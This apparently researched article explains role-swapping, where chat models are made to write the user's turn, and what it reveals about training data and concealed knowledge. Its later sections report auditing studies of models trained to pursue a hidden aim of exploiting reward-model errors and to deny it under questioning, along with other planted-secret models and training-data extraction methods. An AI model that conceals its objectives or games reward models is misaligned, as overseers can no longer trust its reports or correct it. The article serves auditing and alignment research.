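# Making chat models write the user's turn: what it measures and what confounds it

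## How a chat model can be made to write the user's turn

A chat model is a language model trained to answer messages as an assistant. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on chat models. Normally a person writes one side of the conversation and the model writes the other, but nothing in how the model works limits it to that side, and a small change to the input will make it write the person's next message instead. *Role-swapping* means any procedure that makes a chat model write the user's side of a conversation.

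Researchers have chat models write the user's turn because the text may reveal what sort of user the model expects, what its training data contained, or what it withholds when it answers as the assistant. How good an invented user message is as evidence for any of these depends heavily on how the experimenter obtained it.

### A conversation as one string

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation and a few special markers. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the guide to a widely used software library, all language models work this way, whether or not they are trained for chat.

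Suppose a user asks, "Can I freeze cooked rice?" and the assistant answers, "Yes, for about a month." Before the model receives this exchange, software turns it into a single string using a fixed format, the *chat template*. In one common format, each turn consists of an opening marker, the word "user" or "assistant", a line break, the message and a closing marker, with a line break between turns. The tokens that mark whose turn comes next are the *role header*, and the closing marker is the *end-of-turn token*. Any general instructions to the model usually come first, under a third header, "system".

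Chat formats can differ even between models fine-tuned from the same base. In an example from Hugging Face, one model fine-tuned from Mistral-7B wraps each user message in a pair of tags and gives the assistant no header, while another labels both roles. A model performs much worse when it receives the wrong format, and template errors can also spoil the user turns it generates.

To get a reply, the software adds an assistant header to the end of the string. The model continues from there until it produces an end-of-turn token, when the software stops and waits for the user. Hugging Face warns programmers that if they leave out the assistant header, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Role-swapping deliberately makes the model write as the user. The simplest way to do this is to put a user header where the assistant header would go.

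For a user message u made up of tokens u₁, u₂ and so on, the quantity that the experimenter samples from is

p(u | context, user header) = p(u₁ | context, user header) × p(u₂ | context, user header, u₁) × …

with the end-of-turn token as the last factor. Swap in the assistant header and the same expression describes an ordinary reply. One set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, computes both.

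### What training does to the user's side

To build a chat model, developers first pre-train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of general text. This produces a *base model*, which will continue a forum question as readily as the answer below it. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant, first through supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and usually then through reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers. This produces the *assistant persona*, the character the model shows in assistant turns.

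The two stages treat the user's words differently. Training reduces a measure of error, the *loss*: for each token, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. In pre-training every token of text counts. In supervised fine-tuning, developers commonly count only the tokens of assistant turns, a practice known as *assistant-only loss*. An early explicit formula appears in *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of fine-tuning on open data. In slightly simplified notation it is

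L = − Σⱼ mⱼ log p(tⱼ | t₁ … tⱼ₋₁)

where mⱼ is 1 if token tⱼ belongs to an assistant reply and 0 otherwise. The count begins after the assistant marker and ends before the next user marker. The user's question therefore helps the model to predict the answer but is never itself a target. Nor is the user header, so fine-tuning of this kind gives the model no practice in opening a user turn. The experimenter has to open it.

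Developers still leave user turns out of the loss, but their methods vary. Meta left out prompt tokens when it fine-tuned Llama 3, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two variants of Mellum 2. The loss includes every assistant turn for the variant that answers directly, but only the final assistant turn for the variant that reasons first. The recipe in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) masks system prompts and user messages during fine-tuning but not during the additional training stage before it, so any user text in that earlier data counts in full. Some models get no masking at all. According to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for a common fine-tuning tool, programmers must switch on assistant-only loss for ordinary conversational data. Whether a chat model was trained directly on user turns therefore depends on its training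 recipe, which outsiders often do not know.

Even when post-training uses assistant-only loss throughout, it changes how the model predicts the user's turn, though not toward any intended target. Every update that improves the answers alters the same weights that compute p(u | context, user header). The updates also change how the model processes the user's words, because the answers depend on that processing.

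*Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared the base model Qwen2.5 7B with Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model made from it by reinforcement learning on public mathematics and reasoning questions. Many of the questions became more probable after this training, some rising from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, even though the training objective does not explicitly reward the model for reproducing them. The researchers could not identify the mechanism.

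A second comparison, from *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025), is harder to interpret. The paper measured how well several models predict messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT, using perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, for which lower is better. The base version of Llama 3 8B scored 98.29 and the assistant version 26.19. The base model's unfamiliarity with the chat format probably accounts for part of this gap, so the gap alone doesn't show that assistant training taught the model about users. The 1-billion-parameter base model from the same family scored 37.68, far better than the larger base model, which is odd if the score mainly reflects knowledge of how people write.

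A chat model's ability to write a user turn has more than one possible source. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that models write good user requests even when their developers had masked the requests in training. The researchers suggest that the models keep an implicit memory of the requests, but did not test this. Much of the ability could also come from pre-training text, which is full of people asking for things.

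### Four procedures

*Bare user-turn generation* gives the model a user header and lets it continue, with no instruction and no opening words. In the rice example, the string ends with a user header after the assistant's answer. The model might write "Does that go for fried rice too?", repeat the original question word for word, or go on explaining food storage in the assistant's voice. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) used this procedure on 11 models in *Beyond the Assistant Turn* and found all three kinds of result. They write the generated turn as u = M([q; a]), where M is the model, q the user's query and a the assistant's answer. The answer may be the model's own or come from a recorded conversation.

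Xu and colleagues use the same procedure without a preceding conversation. The string holds little more than a user header, so the model has nothing to react to and writes an opening request. When they extended the method to later turns, the smaller of their two models, with 8 billion parameters, sometimes stopped writing as the user, so they added a system prompt to keep it in the role. That is sensible for producing training data, but the result is no longer bare generation, because part of the behaviour now comes from the instruction.

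In a *prefilled user turn* the experimenter also supplies the first words of the message. If the user's second message about rice begins "But last time it", the model might continue with "went mushy. What did I do wrong?" *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) uses the technique to draw out secrets a model has been trained to keep. In one example, the user asks for the secret, the assistant refuses but invites a guess, and the user's next message opens with "Yes, it's:", which the model then completes. The reasoning is that secrecy training mainly affects the assistant persona and may not hold when the model writes as someone else. Auditing researchers use the term *user persona sampling* for both bare and prefilled turns.

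The supplied words do more than save time. If w is the opening and v the continuation, then

p(v | context, user header, w) = p(w, v | context, user header) / p(w | context, user header).

Prefilling therefore limits the sample to messages the model could have written that begin with w. If the model would begin a message that way only once in a million times, the experimenter is sampling very unlikely messages. This can still work for an auditor, who only needs to find the secret, but the samples provide little evidence of what the model's expected user would ordinarily write.

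In *instructed user simulation*, the experimenter keeps the assistant header, pastes the rice conversation into a prompt, and asks in words for the next user message. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) uses a minimal request that begins "Continue the conversation naturally as the user" and places it both in the system prompt and after the conversation. The model writes the user's line as an assistant reply, so the distribution is p(u | instruction, conversation, assistant header). A likely result is "Great, thanks! What's the best way to reheat it?" Naous and colleagues describe such turns as cooperative and structured, and attribute this to post-training, which rewards those qualities in an assistant.

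UserLM-1b and UserLM-8b, which replace the chat model as the writer of the user's turn, are base models trained on the user's side of 343,951 real conversations. They can help show how people write to assistants, but they can't be used to examine the chat model because they have their own weights.

A *two-copy conversation* connects two instances of one model, and each receives the other's messages as user turns. Suppose one copy asks about leftover rice and the other answers, "Yes, for about a month." In the first copy's context, the question is its own earlier assistant turn and the answer is a user turn. Unless a prompt instructs it to write as a person with leftovers, the first copy may well reply as one adviser to another, with "Right, and cool it quickly first."

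In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had two copies of the same model talk for 20 turns on each of 20 controversial topics, with one copy supporting a statement and the other opposing it. When they plotted the replies by similarity of meaning, each model's conversations moved towards their own region. The same happened when both copies had a neutral role, and when they repeated selected runs with new random seeds, the conversations ended in similar places. They also summarise Anthropic's observation of two copies of Claude Opus 4 talking to each other, where more than 90% of conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with hardly any words. This shows where assistant replies lead when they respond to other assistant replies, but it doesn't predict what a human user will type.

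### Access, and why the results do not pool

To use bare or prefilled user turns, the experimenter must control the exact string the model receives, which requires either a model with open weights or an interface that completes raw text. Shekkizhar and colleagues ran open-weight models with modified chat templates. Commercial chat services apply the template themselves, and Barbero and colleagues point out that an outsider would have to find a way to imitate the effect of the special tokens. Cywiński and colleagues classify sampling from a half-written user turn as a black-box method because it doesn't require access to the model's internals, but they call it a non-standard form of access.

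Instructed simulation and two-copy conversations need only an ordinary chat interface, so Ko and Geiping could include closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Published results on bare user turns, by contrast, come mostly from open-weight models. Comparing results across procedures therefore often means comparing different models as well.

Even for a single model, results from these procedures should not be averaged together, because the procedures sample from different distributions. Under assistant-only loss, post-training works directly on text after an assistant header but not on text after a user header. If an instructed simulator writes tidy, agreeable messages, the obvious explanation is that the assistant is writing them. If a bare user turn shows the same manner, the assistant's habits may have spread beyond the assistant's turn, which would be a more surprising finding.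 The usual notation does not distinguish these cases. *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the general task as sampling from P(uₜ | Cₜ₋₁, Ψ), where Cₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far and Ψ describes the speaker, with no term for the role header.

Results can also differ within one procedure. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulators kept to the user's role better when the user and assistant labels in the chat history were swapped, so that the simulator's earlier messages appeared under the assistant header. For Gemma 3, a Google model, the paper kept the original labels, put most of the instructions in the system prompt and moved the final request into a user message. It also deleted the "Okay" that began every Gemma 3 output. These choices are reasonable for getting a usable simulator out of each model, but a difference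 between Gemma 3 and the other models could come from the layout. Temperature, which controls how readily a model samples less likely tokens, is another source of variation.

### What researchers want to know

Experiments of this kind serve five questions, and each asks something different of the generated text.

- **What did the training data hold?** Bare generation from an empty context produces requests that researchers can compare with known training examples, if the developer has published them.
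- **What does the assistant conceal?** Auditors sample user turns from a *model organism*, a model that someone has deliberately given a known hidden trait, and check whether the trait comes out.
- **Does the model anticipate how a user will react?** Here the generated turn has to follow an assistant answer, and the researcher judges whether it responds to what that answer contains.
- **Does the assistant persona dominate the model?** Assistant-like reasoning, manners or refusals in a user turn would suggest that post-training has changed more than the assistant's own lines.
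- **How do people behave with an assistant?** This is the usual purpose of instructed simulation, and the only one of the five for which the generated user has to resemble real users.

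## What generated user turns reveal about training data

The opening messages that a chat model writes after a bare user header reflect its predictions about who will write to it and what they will ask. A large enough sample will reveal those predictions, but not their source. A request for help with Python, for example, could be a memorised training example, a new message that imitates the users in the training data, or a product of what the model learned in pre-training about what people ask chatbots.

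### Magpie

Many companies publish the weights of their chat models but keep the fine-tuning data private. Xu and colleagues developed a method called Magpie to get similar data from the models. The model writes an opening request after a bare user header, then answers it as the assistant. Repeating this produces a dataset of requests and answers without any starting examples.

In 2024, Magpie collected 3 million instruction-response pairs from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 Instruct in 206 GPU hours, and 1 million from the 70-billion version in 614. Further runs on Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 models brought the total to over 11.4 million.

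The smaller Llama model then sorted the larger one's requests by type. More than half asked for information, and the next most common types were creative writing, advice, planning and maths. A safety classifier flagged less than 1% of the data as potentially harmful. Xu and colleagues think the mix of tasks matches what real users ask. But they also mention toxic content as a drawback of data from real users, so the mix would fit a cleaned training set at least as well. The proportions also depend on sampling. Xu and colleagues used temperatures from 1.0 to 1.25, and higher temperatures made the requests more varied and harder.

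The data worked well for training. After fine-tuning on 300,000 filtered pairs, the base version of Llama 3 8B won 25.1% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following that corrects for answer length. Meta's own chat version won 22.9%, and a version fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, won 14.6%. But on grade-school maths problems, the Magpie model scored 47.9% and Meta's scored 71.7%. Xu and colleagues attribute this gap to the small share of reasoning questions in their data.

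None of this shows whether the requests were copies. The answers came from a model that Meta had already trained on more than 10 million examples, and good answers make useful training data whether the requests are copied or new.

### Searching for the originals

Checking generated text for copies of training data requires the original data, so Barbero and colleagues chose two models with public post-training sets, OLMo 2 and Open-Reasoner-Zero. They hypothesized that a chat template's special tokens lead a model to reproduce post-training data because those tokens first appear in post-training, where the model learns what to write after them.

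The researchers prompted OLMo 2 13B with a document-separator token followed by the user header, and generated a million samples at temperature 1. The model often answered its own question too. The researchers then used an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, to embed every sample and all 939,344 supervised fine-tuning examples. The vectors have length 1, so the dot product of two vectors measures how similar the texts are. For each sample, the researchers found the training example with the highest dot product and counted values above 0.95 as memorisation, a threshold they chose by reading examples.

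They also tried the usual method, which compares characters. Levenshtein similarity is

1 − (edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text).

Among 100,000 samples, hardly any reached the customary threshold of 0.9. By a conservative estimate, embeddings found at least ten times as many matches. The researchers plot the scores but give no overall percentage in the text, so this ratio is the main result to quote. In a plain-language summary for the ICML conference, Barbero and colleagues write that models leak ten times more training data "than previously believed". That claim goes further than the result, which compares two ways of counting matches.

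Character matching can miss a copied question when the text around it changes. One sample had the same question as a training example, the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432, but different numbers among the multiple-choice options. The embedding score was 0.986, while the Levenshtein similarity was 0.699. Another sample repeated a question about a bank loan almost word for word but included only the answer, whereas the original had five options and a worked solution.

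But the embedding threshold also lets in looser matches. OLMo 2 wrote a problem about Emily, who was 54 inches tall last year and grew 4 inches more than her brother. In the closest training example, Emily was 55 inches tall and had a sister. The pair scored 0.95. Barbero and colleagues count this as memorisation because their definition includes patterns and templates, but a model that had learned the general form of such problems without storing this one could also have written it. They also found that the model was more likely to reproduce examples if the training set held several versions of them, or if similar text appeared earlier in training, which makes copying and imitation even harder to tell apart.

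The average sample did not match any training example. In a comparison of 1,000 samples per prompt, the mean best score was 0.892 with the user header and 0.857 with only the document token. One pair that scored 0.90 consists of two quite different word problems about renting a car for $40 a day. The gap between the two prompts supports the hypothesis about template tokens, though most of the similarity is present without the header. The study lacks a score for a model that never trained on these examples. That comparison matters because, with 939,344 examples, any competently written maths problem will resemble at least one of them.

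*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes giving Llama 3.2 1B Instruct only the token that begins a text, with no user header, and getting writing that resembled pre-training data. This suggests that, as hypothesized, the opening tokens at least roughly determine which body of training text the output resembles.

Barbero and colleagues also fine-tuned the smaller OLMo 2 7B on the roughly 930,000 generated examples that remained after filtering. It scored 78.5% on grade-school maths, against 73.8% for a copy trained on the original data. On an instruction-following test it scored 50.3%, against 66.2% for the copy, and the researchers suspect that the sample contained too few instruction-following examples. If so, the sample had a different mix of examples from the training set, even with a million draws.

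In the reinforcement learning experiment, the prompt included more than a user header, because Open-Reasoner-Zero's template opens with instructions about reasoning and ends by announcing a problem. Unsurprisingly, the model then wrote problems. More surprisingly, the researchers found that some of the 100,000 samples repeated training questions verbatim, including a long polynomial division, followed by reasoning and the correct answer. The training set contains only the question and the final answer, so the model produced the reasoning itself.

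A question whose probability rose from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ in this training should appear about once in every 100,000 samples, if those probabilities hold after the template's opening. The base model would produce it about once in every 100 billion.

### Why questions outside the loss come back

Barbero and colleagues report that models reproduced prompts verbatim even though those prompts were masked from the loss. One reason to mask prompts is to prevent such memorisation, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns can result from counting prompt tokens in the loss.

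Furukawa and Oprea (2026) test this more directly in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned chat models on about 5,000 maths and coding examples, once with loss on every token and once with loss on the answers only. Then they asked each model for questions on about 400 topics, an average of 100 times per topic, and counted how many training questions it reproduced almost word for word.

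| Model and training data | Before fine-tuning | Loss on all tokens | Loss on answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, OpenMathInstruct | 0.51% | 1.84% | 1.19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenMathInstruct | 0.36% | 2.31% | 0.93% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AceReason | 0.34% | 1.19% | 0.61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AceReason | 0.00% | 1.90% | 0.61% |

In all four cases, masking removed only part of the increase, between half and about 70%. The Llama result on AceReason is the strongest evidence, because those questions average 170 tokens and the model reproduced none before fine-tuning and about 30 afterwards. The models wrote these questions as assistant replies to a request, so a bare user header might give different rates. Part of the increase could also come from learning how questions in these datasets are usually worded. Counting matches against unused questions from the same datasets would show how much.

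Barbero and colleagues suggest a mechanism, which they call speculation. Let Q be a question, A its answer, θ the model's weights and η the size of a training step. A step that makes the answer more probable changes the weights by η∇log P(A | Q), where ∇ denotes the direction of steepest increase. To a first approximation, the question's own log-probability then changes by

Δ log P(Q) ≈ η [∇log P(A | Q)] · [∇log P(Q)].

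If the two directions overlap, the dot product is positive and the question becomes more probable, even though it was not included in the loss. Some overlap is plausible, since dividing polynomials and writing polynomial division questions probably use some of the same weights. But the same overlap should also make similar questions that the model never trained on more probable, so it explains a general drift towards the style of the training set more easily than it explains a verbatim copy.

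Perhaps the answers carry the questions. Worked solutions often restate the problem, and those words do count in the loss. An experiment at OpenAI makes the simplest version of this unlikely. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, fine-tuned models on examples whose answers contained a made-up four-digit code. In some examples the code also appeared in the masked prompt, and in others the prompt hid it. Later they removed the code from the prompt and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave them. Their measure, exposure, is

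log₂(10,000) − log₂(rank of the true code),

which reaches 13.29 when the true code ranks first and is typically about 1 for a guess.

For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, median exposure reached the maximum within 16 repetitions when the prompt did not show the code. When the prompt showed it, median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 repetitions. The model had learned to copy the code rather than remember it. Training on answers that quote the question word for word should therefore teach the model little about the question, but answers that rework it may teach more. Codes that the prompt showed in disguised form, such as binary, gave results in between. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested artificial codes in assistant answers, so applying their results to whole questions in user turns is an extrapolation.

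A third possibility is that the model had seen the questions before post-training. Barbero and colleagues point out that developers increasingly put this kind of data into earlier training stages, where masking is less common. Post-training would then only make existing memories easier to retrieve. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) reports such an effect in tests that request email addresses from the Enron corpus. Like that corpus, Open-Reasoner-Zero's questions were public.

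In reinforcement learning, a model also trains on text it writes itself. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that false statements in a model's own training answers became much more probable after the corresponding update, while comparable statements held out from training did not. A model that restates the problem while reasoning could learn the problem's text in the same way. But if restating is just copying, the OpenAI result suggests the model would learn little from it.

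Experiments could separate these explanations. Using questions written after the model's pre-training would rule out earlier exposure. Removing every restatement of the question from the answers would show how much the answers contribute. To test gradient overlap, researchers could calculate the gradient dot product for each question and see whether it predicts which questions the model reproduces. All of these experiments need a held-out set of similar questions, because a rise in probability that also appears on untrained questions reflects a change of style.

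### One Python request, three readings

In an example from Barbero and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct received only a user header and wrote an ordinary-looking message from someone struggling with Python. The user is trying to use the `zip` function with a generator expression, keeps getting "ValueError: too many values to unpack", and pastes two lines of code. Those lines would actually raise a TypeError, because they pass single numbers to a function that needs sequences. Someone pasting from a real session would have seen the TypeError, so either the model made the request up or the original message in the training data was itself artificial.

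If the model memorised the request, its training data should contain it. Outsiders can't check this because Qwen's post-training data is private, and Barbero and colleagues say only that the sample resembles potential post-training data. Repeated sampling gives weaker evidence. A memorised message should come back with the same function, error and faulty code, while a model that has learned a type of user should vary them.

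The base model helps further. Take the generated message u and a similar Python question u′ that someone wrote after the model's training ended, and calculate

[log p_chat(u) − log p_base(u)] − [log p_chat(u′) − log p_base(u′)],

with the user header before each message. The subtraction removes some of the base model's unfamiliarity with the chat format, which affects both messages. A large positive value would suggest that post-training favoured this particular message. If both messages gained about equally, post-training has made Python questions in general more likely, as one would expect from a learned distribution of users. If neither gained much, the expectation was already there after pre-training. One would want many such pairs, since u is a message the chat model chose to write and its probability will be high for that reason alone.

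OLMo 2 would be a better subject than Qwen for this test, because its training data and the checkpoints between its post-training stages are public. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* uses those checkpoints to trace a harmful behaviour to one stage. They could also show at which stage a given user message became probable.

A base model can show what users drawn from pre-training alone look like, but the experimenter usually has to introduce the conversation in words to get one. The base version of DeepSeek V3.1 was given three such introductions, 50 times each, for a conversation between a human and Claude-5, GPT-5 or Grok-5. It wrote a good deal of incoherent text and some stories and papers about AI. Some of the human users it wrote asked how a pendulum works, or wanted help with maths or code. Many others asked the assistant whether it was conscious, presented it with vague scientific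 theories or set up a role-play. A few wrote like language models.

These users differ considerably from those in Magpie's data, probably because the web preserves remarkable conversations with chatbots but few about `zip`. A plain debugging request after a bare header is therefore evidence of post-training, but weak evidence, because the prompt named famous assistants that did not exist yet, which encourages talk about AI, and because DeepSeek and Qwen are different models. A fairer comparison would give the base and chat versions of one model a neutral introduction.

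Some models also write about programming regardless of whose turn it is. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave models minimal prompts with no topic. GPT-OSS produced programming content 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%, while Llama's most frequent category was literary text, at 9.1%. A Python request from GPT-OSS after a user header would therefore be weak evidence about its expected user unless such requests were clearly more common with the header than without it.

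Researchers can use real chat logs to test whether the generated users resemble actual ones. Two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, contain 652,000 and one million conversations. Researchers could compare the share of Python requests, their length, their spelling mistakes and how often the pasted error fits the pasted code. A match would not show where the model learned to imitate these users, since developers fine-tune on these same collections, as Furukawa and Oprea note. Logs recorded after the model was trained are safer because the model cannot have learned from them. Unusual users are easier to trace to training data than programmers are. For example, one model in AuditBench, a set of models with planted behaviours, generated users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

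Disagreement between generated user turns and the logs is hard to interpret. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compared fifty assistant replies to each of several open-ended prompts and found that a chat model covered far fewer topics than its base model. If user turns narrow in the same way, Python could dominate the sample even if it were only slightly more common than other subjects in the training data.

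## Whether the simulated user gives away what the assistant conceals

So far, generated user turns have served as evidence about a model's training data. Auditors also use them to get a model to state something it withholds when answering as the assistant.

### The argument

The method comes from Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, an Anthropic study from March 2025. It rests on three premises:

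1. The model has the information.
2. Training has taught the model to withhold the information in assistant turns.
3. The withholding belongs to the assistant persona and doesn't carry over to other voices.

If all three hold, the model may write things as the user that it would not write as the assistant. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the study for general readers, describes the personas as "running on the same brain", so they might share knowledge without sharing aims. Here, "knows" and "conceals" describe behaviour. Marks and colleagues call an objective hidden if the model acts on it in a wide variety of settings but generally does not disclose it when asked.

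The simulated user may state the secret, but it also needs a reason to bring it up. Most people who write to a chatbot know nothing about how its developers trained it, so a realistic user would seldom mention the secret even if nothing held the model back. The experimenter therefore has to prompt a mention of it, usually by opening with suspicious questions or by writing the first words of the user's message. But the result shows less about the model as the experimenter adds more prompting.

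Two comparisons help to separate these influences. Let r(M, v, x) be the share of samples that state the secret when model M writes in voice v after context x. If S is the secret-keeping model and S₀ is the same model before anyone gave it the secret, the argument predicts that

r(S, user, x) > r(S, assistant, x) and r(S, user, x) > r(S₀, user, x).

Comparing what the model writes as the user with what it writes as the assistant tests whether the change of role matters. For a fair test, any opening words supplied for the user's turn should also be supplied for the assistant's. Comparing the model trained to conceal the secret with the untuned model tests whether the secret came from training or could have come from the prompt.

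### What the models know and how they withhold it

Marks and colleagues made their model organism from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its hidden objective concerns reward models, which learn to imitate human judgements and then score a chat model's answers during reinforcement learning. The researchers had another Claude model write 522,670 documents set in a world where an Oxford study has found 52 systematic errors in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They trained Haiku on these documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors. The resulting model also exploited the other five on 45% of the occasions that allowed it, compared with 17% for the original Haiku. The researchers conclude that the model had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

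This model clearly has the information. After training on the documents, it assigned an average probability of 90% to the correct answers to multiple-choice questions about them, compared with 42% for the original model. When the researchers asked the finished model directly about the Oxford study, it could describe the study and list all 52 errors. It will discuss the study but withholds the connection between the study and its own behaviour.

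The model's secrecy came largely from reinforcement learning. Before that stage, when someone asked why the model used an unusual naming style in Python code, it mentioned reward-model errors in 23% of its answers. During reinforcement learning, the researchers included prompts designed to get the model to disclose these errors and heavily penalised any answer that touched on the subject. On new prompts of this kind, the disclosure rate fell from 39% to 3%.

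Four teams then audited the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to the weights and a sample of the training data, and all three traced the odd behaviour to the documents. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and didn't find the cause in more than 70 researcher-hours, so the model concealed it reasonably well. None of the teams found the answer by simulating the user. Marks and colleagues tested that technique in a follow-up study, when they already knew what they were looking for.

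Cywiński and colleagues trained three kinds of model with simpler secrets:

- The *Taboo* model, based on Gemma 2 9B, gives hints about a single word (gold, moon or flag, depending on the version) but never says it. The word does not appear in its training data, so the model had to infer it from example hints.
- The *Secret Side Constraint* model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, receives an ordinary question together with an instruction in Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and symbols. It follows the instruction, for example by answering in Polish, but will not reveal what it says.
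- The *User Gender* model, also based on Gemma 2 9B, learned from 500 answers that suit a user of one gender. One version assumes a woman and the other a man, and both deny knowing.

All three models were also trained on examples of the assistant refusing to disclose the secret. In tests that required the secret, they did about as well as untuned models that were given it in plain words.

Researchers planted all of these secrets, as they did in AuditBench, and a planted secret may behave differently from one that arises in ordinary development. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, therefore studied Qwen3, a family of Chinese models that often refuse to answer or answer falsely about subjects such as Falun Gong and the Tiananmen Square protests. They asked two of these models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking,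 90 questions and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts.

There is good evidence that Qwen3-32B has much of this information. For 69% of the facts, its ten ordinary answers to each question stated the fact correctly more often than they contradicted it. The figure for the smaller model was 26%, but it rose to 73% after further training on honesty examples unrelated to China. Outsiders cannot inspect how these models were trained, so the claim that training taught them to withhold the facts is an inference from their behavior.

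### How often the user mentions the secret

To test the user persona, Marks and colleagues wrote nine conversation openings. Seven mentioned or displayed an odd habit, such as recommending films or adding self-referential verses to poems. The other two asked about hidden goals or strange behaviour in general. The model continued each opening 100 times for 500 tokens, writing the assistant's replies and any further user messages. In about half of the samples it left out the markers for the assistant's turn, which made the two voices harder to separate than when the experimenter inserts every marker.

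In one successful sample, the user asks about hidden goals, presses the assistant over several turns and finally asks about an Oxford study of AI biases that no one has mentioned. The researchers also sampled *narration*, in which the model completes ordinary prose about the assistant. Most of these prompts describe strange behaviour and stop just before giving the reason.

| Text that the model wrote | Samples that revealed the secret | Rate |
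|---|---|---|
| User's turns after suspicious openings | 11 of 900 | 1.2% |
| Assistant's turns after suspicious openings | 2 of 900 | 0.2% |
| User's turns after ordinary openings | 3 of 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Assistant's turns after ordinary openings | 6 of 3,000 | 0.2% |
| Narration about the assistant | 57 of 500 | 11.4% |
| Text from an empty prompt | 12 of 500 | 2.4% |

After suspicious openings, the simulated user gave away the secret more often than the assistant did, as the argument predicts. But there were only 13 disclosures, 11 of them by the user. If the user and the assistant had been equally likely to make each disclosure, the user would have made at least 11 about 1% of the time. That calculation treats the samples as independent, but they share nine openings, so it probably overstates the evidence.

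The user's advantage disappeared after ordinary openings. Writing as the user is therefore not enough to make the model reveal the secret; the conversation also has to lead towards it. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model infers from a suspicious opening that the user is interrogating the assistant, and continues accordingly. Most of the suspicious openings depend on knowing the model's odd habits, so an auditor would have to discover some of those first.

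Even a rate of 1.2% may be enough for an auditor. The chance of at least one disclosure in n samples is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ,

where r is the rate per sample. To have a 95% chance, an auditor would need about 244 samples of simulated conversation or 25 of narration. The auditor would also have to recognise the disclosure. During the blind audit, one team sampled from an empty prompt and got a few long texts that briefly mentioned reward-model errors, but did not notice them.

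Given an empty prompt, with no conversation and no persona to adopt, the model revealed the secret twice as often as the simulated user did. The comparison slightly favors the empty prompt, because the simulated user shared the 500 tokens with the assistant. It still suggests that much of the leakage came from the training documents rather than from anything particular to the user's turns. The researchers added these documents late in Haiku's training and put a special tag before each one to make the model less likely to produce similar text without the tag, but it still produced some.

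Marks later described simulating the user as "only marginally effective" and narration as much more effective. He also warned that training on documents that openly describe the trait may have made it easier for voices other than the assistant to state it. He expected the empty-prompt rate would be about zero if developers had mixed the documents into the original pre-training. This objection applies especially to narration, because a passage explaining why an AI model behaves strangely is the kind of text the documents contain.

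The simulated user's question about the Oxford study has a similar explanation. To ask it, the model only has to recall that the study exists and associate it with odd behaviour by an AI, not report its own aims. The question is still useful to an auditor, because the assistant will describe the study to anyone who asks about it by name. But if no training document spelled out a hidden aim, the simulated user would have no such phrase to repeat.

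These controls change the prompt but not the model. A run on the original Haiku would help most with the narration results. That model would be very unlikely to produce the name of a fictional Oxford study, but it might well attribute an assistant's strange behaviour to faulty reward models, a common topic in writing about AI. Some of the 57 narrated disclosures could be guesses of that kind.

### Whether the concealment stays in the assistant's turn

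Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, most directly test whether concealment is specific to the assistant persona. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents, then taught it to exploit the errors by showing it pairs of better and worse answers. In the final stage, one answer in each pair revealed the model's objective under questioning and the other concealed it. They sampled user turns and narration at successive stages of training, 100 times each at temperature 1.

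Before the final stage, both kinds of text often revealed the objective, narration more often. After that stage, both almost never did. In the paper's example, the earlier model's simulated user complains about needless decimal places, mentions studies of this habit in AI models and suggests that training may be the cause. The later model's user only asks the assistant what its purpose is.

The final stage taught the model what to say as the assistant, but it also changed what the model wrote as the user and as a narrator, which counts against the idea that concealment belongs only to the assistant persona. Before the final stage, the assistant also confessed when an automated interrogator questioned it, so the user's openness at that point is little evidence that concealment depends on the persona. Sheshadri and colleagues found no stage at which the user was open while the assistant was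 reliably secretive.

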